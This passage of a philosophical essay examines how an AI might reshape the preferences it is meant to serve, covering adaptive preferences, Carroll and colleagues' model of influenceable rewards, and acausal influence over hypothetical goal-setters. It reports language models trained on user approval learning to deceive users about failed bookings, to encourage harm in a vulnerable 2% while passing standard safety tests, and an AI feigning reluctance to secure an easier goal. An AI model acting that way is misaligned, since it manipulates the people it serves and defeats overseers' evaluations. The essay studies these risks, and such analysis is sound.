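One could also accept more of Arneson's conclusion. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the desire theory against the charge that getting what you want can be bad for you when the desire is pointless, poorly cultivated or artificially aroused. He argues that such desires either are not defective or are defective in a way the theory can accommodate. For instance, the theory can explain why a cigarette is bad for a smoker who also wants to live to see his grandchildren, but only because the cigarette frustrates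 that other desire. In an outcome like C, the AI's choice may have reshaped people's desires so thoroughly that none conflict with that choice.

### Adaptive preferences

People also come to want only what they can get without anyone having planned it. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive* when people form them in response to limits on their options. (Von Weizsäcker uses the word more broadly, for preferences that settle wherever a person ends up.)

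A girl who cannot go to school may conclude that school is for other people. Suppose she would rate her life without schooling at 7. With schooling, she would have greater ambitions and more disappointments, and would rate her life at 6. The self-rating rule favours keeping her out of school, and would do so even if her educated self rated the life without schooling at 1.

Adaptation is sometimes a good response to misfortune, as when a pianist who loses the use of a hand comes to love composing. Discounting only desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or a lack of opportunity, would allow for such cases, but it would also discount the man's desire for a grandfather clock even once he has that desire and a clock would seem to do him good. It would also leave an AI free to use causes of the right kind. If education and open discussion are acceptable, the AI can look for a future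 in which they happen to produce people who are very easy to please.

### Adding up the preferences of everyone who will exist

So far we have considered an AI that changes what people want, but an AI could also change who exists. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) gives a formula that makes this possibility easy to study. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Earlier formal versions start from a list of agents and their utility functions, but Oesterheld wants to derive both from a purely physical description of the world.

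His worlds are cellular automata, in which each cell is in one of a finite number of states and a fixed rule updates all the cells at every time step. A *history* h is the entire sequence of states. A *structure* s is the pattern in some finite set of cells at one step i. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how plausible it is that a structure has the utility function u:

P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

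Here P(s at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to have that structure there. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions, and P(s at i) is the prior probability of the structure. The value of a history is then

Σ_i Σ_s Σ_u P(u | s at i) × u(h),

which adds up over all time steps, all structures present at each step, and all possible utility functions. Each u is a fixed function of the history, so nobody's preferences shift. There is feedback all the same, because the history determines which structures exist and therefore which utility functions carry weight.

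Two features of the formula make it harder to raise the total by creating many easily satisfied agents. First, the formula gives a goal little weight if many other structures would serve it equally well, because an agent with that goal would have had little reason to choose this one. A pebble therefore does not count as having a strong wish to lie still. Second, the formula favours simple utility functions, which reduces the weight of goals contrived to fit a particular structure. Oesterheld intends structures with no real goal to get most of their weight from constant utility functions, which assign every outcome the same value.

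But these safeguards only affect whether a structure counts as having a goal, not how hard the goal is to satisfy. An AI could build machines that are very well designed to light up cells, and put them where the cells are already lit. Limiting each machine's utility to 1 does not prevent this, because it does not limit the number of machines. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, that not caring has a value of 0, and that each machine has a probability of 0.8 of having a goal that the history completely satisfies. Leaving aside overlapping structures, a million machines add 800,000 to the total at each step. If building them lowers the utility of a thousand people by 0.5 each at each step, the loss is only 500.

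The size of the gain depends on the value assigned to not caring. Oesterheld regards constant utility functions as irrelevant to decisions, which is true as long as the AI cannot replace one structure with another. If it can turn rubble into machines, the constant affects its decisions. With a value of 0.9 for not caring, each machine scores 0.98 and the rubble it replaces scores 0.9, so a million machines add 80,000 instead of 800,000. Rubble would also score higher than a person with half of her wishes met.

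Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. He adds that this is difficult to check because nobody can compute the formula.

niplav (2023), a blogger, describes a less exotic version. Suppose that genes affect how strongly people want to have been born, and that we can select for them. If the preferences of possible people count, we should apparently produce as many people with this desire as we can, although wanting very much to be alive is not the same as enjoying life. With no restriction to human beings, the creature with the strongest desire to exist might be something like a microscopic web of diamond. niplav also points out that counting only existing preferences may not help, because one of them might be a wish for as many copies of itself as possible.

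### Can idealisation expose manufactured contentment?

The obvious reply is that the proposals for AI rely on the preferences of idealised people, not merely contented ones like those in these examples. If the girl thinks school is for other people because her teachers lied to her about what girls can learn, her idealised self will know better. If she has never imagined an education, her idealised self will have a vivid idea of one. Idealisation may also undermine a desire by revealing its origin, as when a man learns that he took up a cause only to impress a friend.

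Each of these corrections works because the contentment depends on a mistake or on something left out. A change in what someone values for its own sake need not depend on either. Suppose that the people in C know exactly how the AI brought about their tastes. They may reply that every taste has a cause, and that theirs at least came with a good life. The score of 10 in the table already comes from an idealised evaluator, so no one can object to it by appealing to further idealisation. Anyone who relies on idealisation to rule out that score has to argue that no evaluator like C's could exist.

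That requires *convergence*: every evaluator, whichever outcome produced it, ranks the outcomes alike. In symbols, for any outcomes v and w and any options x and y,

u_v(x) ≥ u_v(y) if and only if u_w(x) ≥ u_w(y).

Here is a version of the table that meets the condition:

| Evaluator | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Produced by A | 7 | 8 | 0 |
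| Produced by B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Produced by C | 20 | 30 | 10 |

In every row, B now ranks first, A second and C last. B is the only stable option, and repeated evaluation reaches it in one step from any starting point. The AI's choice cannot affect the ranking that guides it, because all the rankings are the same. Likewise, the monastic and political versions of the woman in the earlier example would agree on which life she should have.

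The self-rating rule can fail even when the evaluators' rankings converge. The self-ratings in this table are 7, 6 and 10, so the rule still selects C, which every evaluator ranks last. For the rule to work, the scores must agree as well as the rankings. If the evaluators also rank all lotteries over the outcomes the same way, and score each lottery by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, their scores can differ only in unit and zero point. With a common unit and zero point, the rows are identical and each self-rating is a score on the shared utility function.

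### Should we expect convergence?

There is a reasonable case that idealised evaluators would agree. Many disagreements about what to do come from different beliefs about the facts. Two parents who argue about a vaccine usually both want a healthy child, and would agree if they knew what the vaccine did. Idealisation gives all the evaluators the same facts, including knowledge of what it is like to live each other's lives. They also start from a shared human psychology, which may lead their views to converge again after enough reflection.

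Partial agreement can be useful. If every evaluator puts B first, B is the only stable option, however much they disagree about A and C. Reflective people with very different values could also agree to rule out many outcomes, such as one in which the AI grinds every mountain into gravel.

The main reason for doubt is that people can learn from information how to get what they want, but may not learn from it what to want for its own sake. The woman who could enter a monastery or politics may be torn between devotion and ambition. With more facts, she will learn what each life involves, but she need not learn how much devotion matters compared with ambition. If a machine's goal were written in a separate part of its program, we could increase the machine's knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. But a person's values are mixed up with her habits, beliefs and ways of thinking. On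 the view that idealised preferences determine what is good for her, there is also no separate record of her values to check the result against.

The order of her experiences may matter too. If she spends fifty years in the monastery and then fifty in politics, she may come to see politics as vanity. In the opposite order, she may come to see the monastery as an escape from responsibility. She would have both experiences either way, so requiring full information does not determine which verdict to trust.

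Someone therefore has to choose a procedure for idealising her. A procedure that favours calm over passion, or consistency over keeping all her commitments, already contains a judgement about values. She could choose the procedure herself, but her present views about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken. We could instead ask which procedure she would choose after idealisation, but we would already need an idealisation procedure to answer that.

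A test that accepts any procedure the resulting person endorses is far too easy to pass. Effective indoctrination would pass it, because it leaves people grateful for having been shown what they now believe is the truth. The test has the same defect as the self-rating rule, since it relies on approval from someone the procedure has created.

Even if we found that every version of a person agreed, their agreement would not be conclusive. They might agree because each had met the same irresistible argument or experience, and being persuaded by it need not have improved them. A sensible but imperfect test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything at all. Love of her home town would fail this test, because she would have become attached to a different town if she had grown up there, yet we do not usually regard such love as brainwashing.

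This suggests that idealised preferences are most likely to converge where people differ because of factual mistakes, and least likely to converge where an AI can reshape what people care about most, though it does not prove that they diverge. The self-rating rule also lets a single exceptional outcome determine the choice. Suppose that 999 out of a thousand outcomes produce evaluators who agree on how to score every outcome, and that the remaining one produces an evaluator who adores its own outcome. If that evaluator's self-rating is the highest of the thousand, the rule selects that outcome, even if the other 999 evaluators all rank it last.

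## Models and experiments in which an AI changes the preferences it serves

Idealised agents, who would have full information and unlimited time to reflect, cannot be studied directly, so the studies in this section examine the preferences of actual people or of programs that imitate them. These studies can show whether an AI changes what people say they want, how long the change lasts, and whether ordinary training leads an AI to exploit people's reactions. Although they cannot show that better-informed versions of the same people would disagree, they are still relevant to that question, because any idealisation must start from someone's actual psychology, and some of the changes an AI causes might remain after idealisation.

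### A decision process with changing preferences

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one with certain probabilities, and a single reward function that never changes scores the step. The AI looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total score over a number of steps called the *horizon*.

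*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the person's preferences can change. The model adds her cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she scores a step, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she would give, in cognitive state θ, to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. She can therefore score steps that she would live through in a different cognitive state, just as u_w could score outcomes other than w.

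A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach. Convergence would rule out such cases.

Treating the person's preferences as part of the state of the world, and writing a single reward function that takes them into account, does not remove the ambiguity. Someone still has to decide whether this function scores a step by the preferences she has before it, by those she has after it, or by some others. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with fixed rewards can represent the problem under any of these choices, provided that its states record the whole history, so the mathematics does not determine which choice to make.

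### Alice's diet

Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier wish or her present one.

In a second version, the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and she eats badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although this might have horrified the earlier Alice.

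An example with invented numbers shows how the verdict depends on whose scores count. Suppose each month the assistant can hold Alice to her diet, soothe her and order fast food, or do nothing. Soothing her reassures her permanently from the next month on. Otherwise she stays worried, as she would have without the assistant.

| Scored by | Month of dieting | Month of fast food | Month of inaction |
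|---|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Reassured Alice | −2 | 8 | 0 |

The worried Alice scores a year of dieting at 48 and a year of fast food at −72. The reassured Alice scores these at −24 and 96. If Alice scores each month according to her preferences at the time, fast food gets −6 for the first month and 8 for each of the other eleven, for a total of 82, compared with 48 for dieting.

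Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which amount to eight answers to the question of whose scores count. Applied to Alice, they give these results:

| Notion | Whose scores count | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Her self at the start | Diet |
| Final | Her self at the end | Fast food |
| Real-time | Her self at each moment | Fast food |
| Myopic | Her present self, looking one step ahead | Diet |
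| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the AI | Diet |
| Constrained real-time | Her self at each moment, but the AI must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Diet |
| Privileged | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on the self |
| Unambiguous desirability | All her selves, none of whom may prefer inaction | A mixture of the two |

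### How the eight notions fail

Scoring by final preferences applies the highest-self-rating rule to a process that unfolds over time, and it has the same fault. The assistant would soothe Alice even if it had only one month, because a reassured Alice would score that month at 8, whereas a worried Alice would score a month of dieting at 4. Carroll and colleagues liken this way of scoring to the standard method of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. A model can then earn a high score by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

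The real-time notion resembles the objective of a recommender system trained to maximise clicks, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Which option scores higher depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Over three months, dieting scores 12 and fast food 10. Over four months, fast food scores 18 and dieting 16, because there is more time to make up for the bad first month. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two sets of preferences, where a person can move from the first to the second but not back. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises real-time scores over a long enough horizon will bring the change about.

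Shortening a recommender's horizon removes its incentive for slow manipulation but can introduce an incentive for quick tricks such as clickbait. People score clickbait highly when they first see it, but it leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it, while one that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Using Alice's initial preferences prevents the assistant from changing the scores by changing her mind, but the assistant would then hold her to the diet even if she later had excellent reasons to give it up. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. If Bob is already one at the start, the AI keeps showing him this material and draws him back in if he loses interest.

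A rule that ignores changes in preferences can still cause them. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An AI that follows his initial preferences encourages him, and continues to do so after he becomes a poet and hates it. Derek's life as a poet is unstable in the same way as the marriage in Bykvist's example. This limits what designers can expect from "uninfluenceable" learning, one of the ways of fixing utility functions in advance.

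Two of the notions refer to how people's preferences would have developed without the AI. Scoring by these natural shifts allows for a person growing up and changing her mind, but gives the AI no credit for helping her improve more than she would have alone. It would also lead the AI to steer Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. The constrained version avoids this by forbidding the AI to influence his preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, however, the best the AI can do under this constraint is nothing, which would be a strange result for an AI acting as a tutor or therapist.

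Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as an example of privileged preferences. Nobody ever needs to have these preferences, so they can be those of an idealised agent. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this notion if the designers choose the preferences well. But that choice is a value judgement, and serving the chosen preferences may still lead people to oppose them, as happens to Derek.

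The last notion, which the paper itself proposes, allows an AI to follow a policy only if each of the person's possible selves would score it at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. Nine months of dieting and three of fast food would get 18 from the worried Alice and 6 from the reassured Alice, so both prefer this mixture to inaction. Eight months of dieting and four of fast food would also pass, and the rule does not determine which mixture to choose. If the reassured Alice gave a month of dieting −10 instead of −2, no mixture would satisfy both selves, and the AI would have to do nothing.

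### Two cases with the same mathematics

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. While she is tired, she does not want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is too tired to welcome it. This case has exactly the same actions, scores and transitions as Bob's. Many people would like the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores and transitions can do both.

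Someone who favours idealised preferences can reasonably reply that idealisation would undo some of these changes and leave others alone. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories presumably depends on false beliefs and would not outlast their correction, while Diana's gratitude does not depend on any obvious mistake. The model treats both kinds of change alike because it counts beliefs and moods as part of the cognitive state. But this reply does not help with Derek, who already knows that poetry will not make him happy and wants it anyway.

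The paper's overall finding is that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious, so there may be no straightforward solution. The examples are small, and the authors built them to expose weaknesses. This is enough to show that a notion fails somewhere, but it does not tell us how often it would fail in practice. One could also dispute some of the verdicts. If the numbers for Alice are right, a defender of real-time scores might say, she really is better off reassured. This again assumes that both selves use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which changes in preference are legitimate. (Criteria for legitimate change come up again in the section on weighing possible sets of preferences.)

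### Training a language model on users' approval

The model shows when an AI would benefit from influencing people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether training would produce such strategies. Experiments on real people would have been expensive and, given the subjects of the conversations, ethically doubtful.

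They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked to users played by another language model, whose reactions became a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The training made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the updated model. Four kinds of conversation gave it different opportunities:

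- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model came to encourage them.
- In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. The model came to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model came to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead.

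Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

These results depend on every user rewarding bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Each user's background description hinted at which group they belonged to, for instance by implying that they were gullible or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible.

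The researchers tried two main safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove conversations that looked harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, although no version they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

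Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were also poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. An evaluation that averages over many users can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few of them.

Only part of this involves changing what people want. The therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, and the booking users wanted a ticket throughout and were deceived about whether they had one. The advice conversations come closest to the easy-desires problem, because the model raised its ratings by steering undecided people towards actions that would leave them in a better mood to rate it. But this result depended on the assumption that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. The experiment is therefore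 stronger evidence that training teaches models to exploit weaknesses in the people who supply feedback than that it teaches models to change those people's values.

The researchers found the effect in Gemma-2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters, though these are all small and dated by current standards. It is also unclear how well simulated users stand in for real ones. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks when training relied on the approval of human annotators. Simulated users may also matter in their own right. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper about misalignment among language models that compete for audiences, cites a growing body of work suggesting that training on simulated users is a promising way to improve models.

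### Changing an answer and changing a value

Suppose a woman is asked on Monday which of two patients should get a kidney, and chooses A. On Thursday she chooses B. She may have been tired on Monday, or have learned since then that A's body will probably reject the organ, or have come to care less that A has children to support. Idealisation would correct for the tiredness and take the medical fact into account, but if she now cares less about the children, her idealised self may be different.

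Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public questions of this sort in up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. They analysed responses from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons between hypothetical patients, and six of these comparisons were repeated, appearing twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

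This instability made people harder for an AI to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how consistent their answers were and by how much the decision rules inferred from those answers shifted between sessions. One kind of model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

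Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were getting tired, or working out what they really thought. An AI should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

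These people changed their minds without an AI trying to influence them, so they provide a baseline for studies in which an AI did try. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral short scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below.

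When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately after the conversation, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8, among the 47 people who returned. Ratings in the control condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the manipulation.

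The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. The control ratings started close to the middle on average, so they would drift little. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this drift as an explanation. A chatbot that sometimes pushed high ratings higher would have been a more direct test.

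Even if the conversations caused the whole shift, they may not have changed anyone's values. Participants rated the same scenarios they had discussed, so someone might remember a good excuse for this particular manager and still care about fairness as much as before. The effect on punishment ratings was also small and inconsistent, though people who had come to take a kind of wrongdoing more seriously might be expected to want it punished more. Overall, this effect had disappeared after two weeks, although people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did favour more punishment by then. Teng and colleagues note that their instructions to the chatbot targeted only immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement.

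Political preferences raise the same difficulty. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing for higher defence spending and chatbots arguing for lower spending moved people's preferences in opposite directions. But someone can change her preferred budget after hearing a new claim about what the army needs, without caring any more or less about security.

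An AI can also affect preferences without arguing for anything. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI's instructions were only to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

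This gap may exaggerate how much talking to the AI made people prefer it. Before the conversations, 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other already preferred the AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who talked to a human and moved away from the AI, perhaps because they found the human less judgemental than they had expected. But talking to an AI rather than a human did make people who had originally wanted a human more likely to choose an AI next time. In each group, most people ended up preferring the kind of partner they had just talked to, much as Bykvist's philosopher will come to prefer whichever career he chooses.

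Much of this could be learning. People who had asked for a human and got the AI came to think it offered more emotional support than they had expected. An idealised agent would already know this, so idealising each person before and after the experiment might give the same preference.

Longer exposure may have a different effect. In a 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with ChatGPT. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. After a month of confiding in an AI, someone could have learned that it is a better listener than she thought, or her wish to be known by other people could have weakened. The shift in her preference does not show which happened. If the wish has weakened, more information about AI would not necessarily restore it.

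## Influence between an AI and the hypothetical people who set its goal

The people in these experiments were real and the AI could talk to them, but the person who sets the AI's goal in Christiano's version of indirect normativity is only a mathematical model. The AI cannot flatter, frighten or drug her. But if she thinks about the AI while working out what goal to give it, her conclusion may depend on what the AI would do, so there can be feedback even though no real person changes.

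### How an AI could affect someone who does not exist

Suppose that the modelled people, or *deliberators*, must give the AI one of two goals: to cure every disease, or to cure the common cold. They simulate the AI to see how it would do with each. The AI aims for the highest score it can get on whichever goal it receives, and it could follow either of two policies:

| AI's policy | Score if the goal is to cure every disease | Score if the goal is to cure the cold |
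|---|---|---|
| Willing | 60 | 95 |
| Reluctant | 0 | 95 |

The deliberators would much rather have an AI that gets most of the way to curing every disease than one that cures colds, but a cure for colds is better than nothing. If the simulated AI is willing to pursue the harder goal, they give it that goal and it scores 60. If it is reluctant, they settle for colds and it scores 95. The AI therefore scores higher by being reluctant, and it never has to carry out its refusal because the deliberators avoid the goal it would refuse. Its reluctance works like a threat, although the AI has not communicated with anyone.

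If the deliberators never examine the AI, reluctance is pointless. They choose the harder goal whatever the AI's policy is, and a willing AI then scores 60 while a reluctant one scores 0.

Decision theorists call this kind of influence *acausal*, because the real AI's decision causes nothing to happen in a hypothetical simulation. But the real AI and the simulated one run the same program, so they make the same decision, just as two calculators show the same answer to the same sum. Whether the AI would exploit this depends on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause, so the AI would treat its goal as settled and pursue it. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a simulation, so the AI would have a reason to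 be reluctant.

### The exchange of 2012

This worry came up in 2012 in the comments on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the post that introduced Christiano's formalisation to LessWrong. One comment explained that the hypothetical process would probably output a single number, which the AI would try to make high, rather than a description of a goal. An advantage of this design is that nobody has to decide in advance what sort of thing a utility function should rank, since the deliberators can work that out.

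A commenter replied that the AI might use acausal control to make the hypothetical human output a definition that was easy to maximise, and added that this seemed a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the human was supposed to output. That seems right, because even if the deliberators output a utility function instead of a number, an AI that cares how well it does on "whatever they choose" still has to compare success at one goal with success at another, and the comparison may favour an easy goal.

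Another commenter answered that the AI does not control the deliberation if the deliberation does not listen to the AI. The people deliberating are in a box and must keep the AI out, which reverses the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in. The deliberation should therefore take no input and deliver its result blindly. The deliberators should also not run the AI inside their own environment, but the commenter saw this as part of the general rule against running dangerous AIs rather than an additional problem.

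Judging from a later comment, Christiano did not accept a permanent separation. He replied that the deliberators do let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because this is how they control it. They could also define a utility function that invokes the AI, but he thought this made no real difference.

This puzzled the other participants, who tried to work out what the deliberators were supposed to keep out. One asked how an AI that maximises a utility function written by simulated humans differs from an AI that maximises a number the simulated humans compute themselves. In the second case, the computation has to refer to the AI somewhere, or the AI's behaviour could not affect the number. The answer was that the AI should control the utility value, since raising it is the AI's job, but should not control the researchers who prepare the definition of that value.

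D(a) is the score that a definition D gives when the AI follows policy a. The AI should choose a to raise D(a) with D held fixed. If the deliberators would write a different definition D_a for each policy a, the score becomes D_a(a), which has the same form as the self-rating u_w(w). Judged by the harder goal, switching from willing to reluctant loses 60 points. But the switch also replaces that goal with the easier one, which adds 95 points, for a net gain of 35.

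### Why the deliberators might look at the AI anyway

One participant in the 2012 thread suggested that Christiano regarded the separation as a safety rule rather than as fundamental. On this reading, the deliberators may drop or modify the rule once they understand enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

The deliberators would have good reasons to look at the AI. If it cannot cure every disease, deliberators who refuse to look at it will choose that harder goal and get nothing. Christiano also wanted them to be free to simulate the AI and then choose a number that would shape its behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. They could watch the AI reasoning about them as they decided how to reward it. The number would not have to express anyone's real values, so long as it led the AI to turn itself into something that served those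 values. This plan would work only if the deliberators knew how the AI would respond.

The deliberators could resolve to choose the harder goal even if their simulation shows a reluctant AI. An AI that predicts this has nothing to gain from reluctance. But the AI could also resolve to stay reluctant whatever the deliberators do, and if both sides keep to their resolutions, the AI scores 0 and no disease gets cured. I do not expect better reasoning on both sides to settle who gives way.

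The AI may influence the deliberation even if all input is forbidden. *Controlling Constant Programs*, another LessWrong discussion, concerns an agent whose decisions affect a program that takes no parameters. The program represents the world, and its code usually contains one or more copies of the agent, so its result depends on what the agent decides. A deliberation could depend on the AI in the same way if the deliberators, though told nothing about the AI, knew enough computer science to write something like it themselves.

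The hypothetical people would probably also guess why they are there. Christiano says that someone with apparently unlimited computing power would soon realise that she was in a hypothetical situation, and that discovering this about himself would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. So the procedure can change these people's values just by putting them in this situation, without any influence from the AI.

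Other agents might interfere as well. A few months before his formalisation, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considered definitions that identify a person as the simplest program that fits some data. An agent with far greater resources could simulate the person and alter her surroundings without her noticing, and so control what the definition yields. This could happen even if the deliberators ignore the AI they are instructing.

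### What isolation costs

Shielding the deliberators from all outside influence also cuts them off from outside help. A critic in the 2012 thread imagined locking someone in a box for life to decide whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the real proposal gives the person unlimited computing power, which she could use to build a very pleasant environment and fill it with colleagues, including copies of herself.

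The critic still objected that small early decisions about the environment could have large effects on later ones, and that a person who can simulate any companion she likes may never address the question. Another commenter pointed out that she would have to keep her own values from drifting while organising a society of simulated people, which is far too much for one person.

We can describe these failures from outside the deliberation, so it is hard to accept that whatever it produces is by definition what we value. If the deliberators end up bitter or addicted, we will want to say that they got our values wrong. A defender can answer that the deliberators also know about these dangers and can take precautions. Precautions make a good result more likely, but this answer treats the deliberation as a fallible way of finding out what we value.

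*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 reply to Christiano, objects that his proposal leaves all the details of extrapolation to simulated people. It recommends working out how humans make decisions and what standards they use to judge their own decision-making, then applying those standards directly. Without a society of deliberators, an AI would have fewer people to bargain with. But this method is still meant to find what we would wish "if we knew more", and someone who knew more would presumably know about the AI. A defender of Christiano's proposal answered that, for the moment, delegating the problem was the only approach that looked viable.

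It would also be a mistake to rely on the AI's inability to predict the deliberators. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* imagines giving the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a code from which it cannot recover the original. Under the goal's definition, the hypothetical process recovers the data by trying every possibility, so the definition still picks out the same person. An AI that knew only this definition could not manipulate her, but it also could not work out that she objects to torture.

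Designers could instead leave the deliberators free to think about the AI and change what the AI takes into account. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* develops an idea of the AI researcher Chris Olah, in which an AI maximises its reward but ignores any effect its action has through the program that determines the reward. In the disease example, the AI would hold the goal fixed when comparing its policies, so it would gain nothing from reluctance. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) addresses the related problem of AIs that learn their values during development, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Both ideas fix the utility function in advance, which is the subject of the next section.

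### The 2021 definition of utility

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, proposed a different definition in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Roughly, a person today considers the people who might exist a little later and chooses one she would trust to judge in her place. That person chooses someone in the same way, and the chain continues until someone near the end says how good things are. The people in the chain live in possible futures of the real world, where an AI protects them while they learn and reflect.

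An AI might be able to gain a great deal of power without being able to reason about the enormous computation in the 2012 definition. The newer definition requires only predictions about people and possible futures, which an AI seeking power should be good at making. One objection is that the chain may lead to someone in a very unlikely future, and the AI could gain power without learning to predict such futures. Christiano's answer is to choose people who closely resemble those who will really exist.

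The 2012 deliberators soon realise that they are hypothetical. In the 2021 definition, the people in the chain would ideally be indistinguishable from real people, so that none of them could tell from her surroundings that she was helping to set an AI's goal. This also protects the evaluation, because someone who did not know she was choosing the AI's goal could hardly bargain with the AI over it.

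To keep the hypothetical person ignorant of her influence on the AI, the procedure has to ask her only what she wants to happen next in her own world. Suppose that people in one possible future ask for a cure, and their AI cannot provide it because it failed to gather the resources years earlier. Their unmet request counts against that future, so the AI in the present has a reason to act differently. The people who asked do not know that their disappointment has this effect.

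One of these hypothetical people may grow wise enough to see that something went badly wrong in her past, and that if she reports it, the AI will steer away from her world and she will never exist. She then has a strong motive to claim that everything is fine. If people in every possible future do the same, their reports give the AI no reason to prefer one future to another. Self-ratings have the same weakness, except that there the high scores come from altered tastes rather than a wish to exist. Christiano thinks it is unclear how to handle this problem, and suspects that many other approaches to defining values have a worse form of it.

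### Siren worlds

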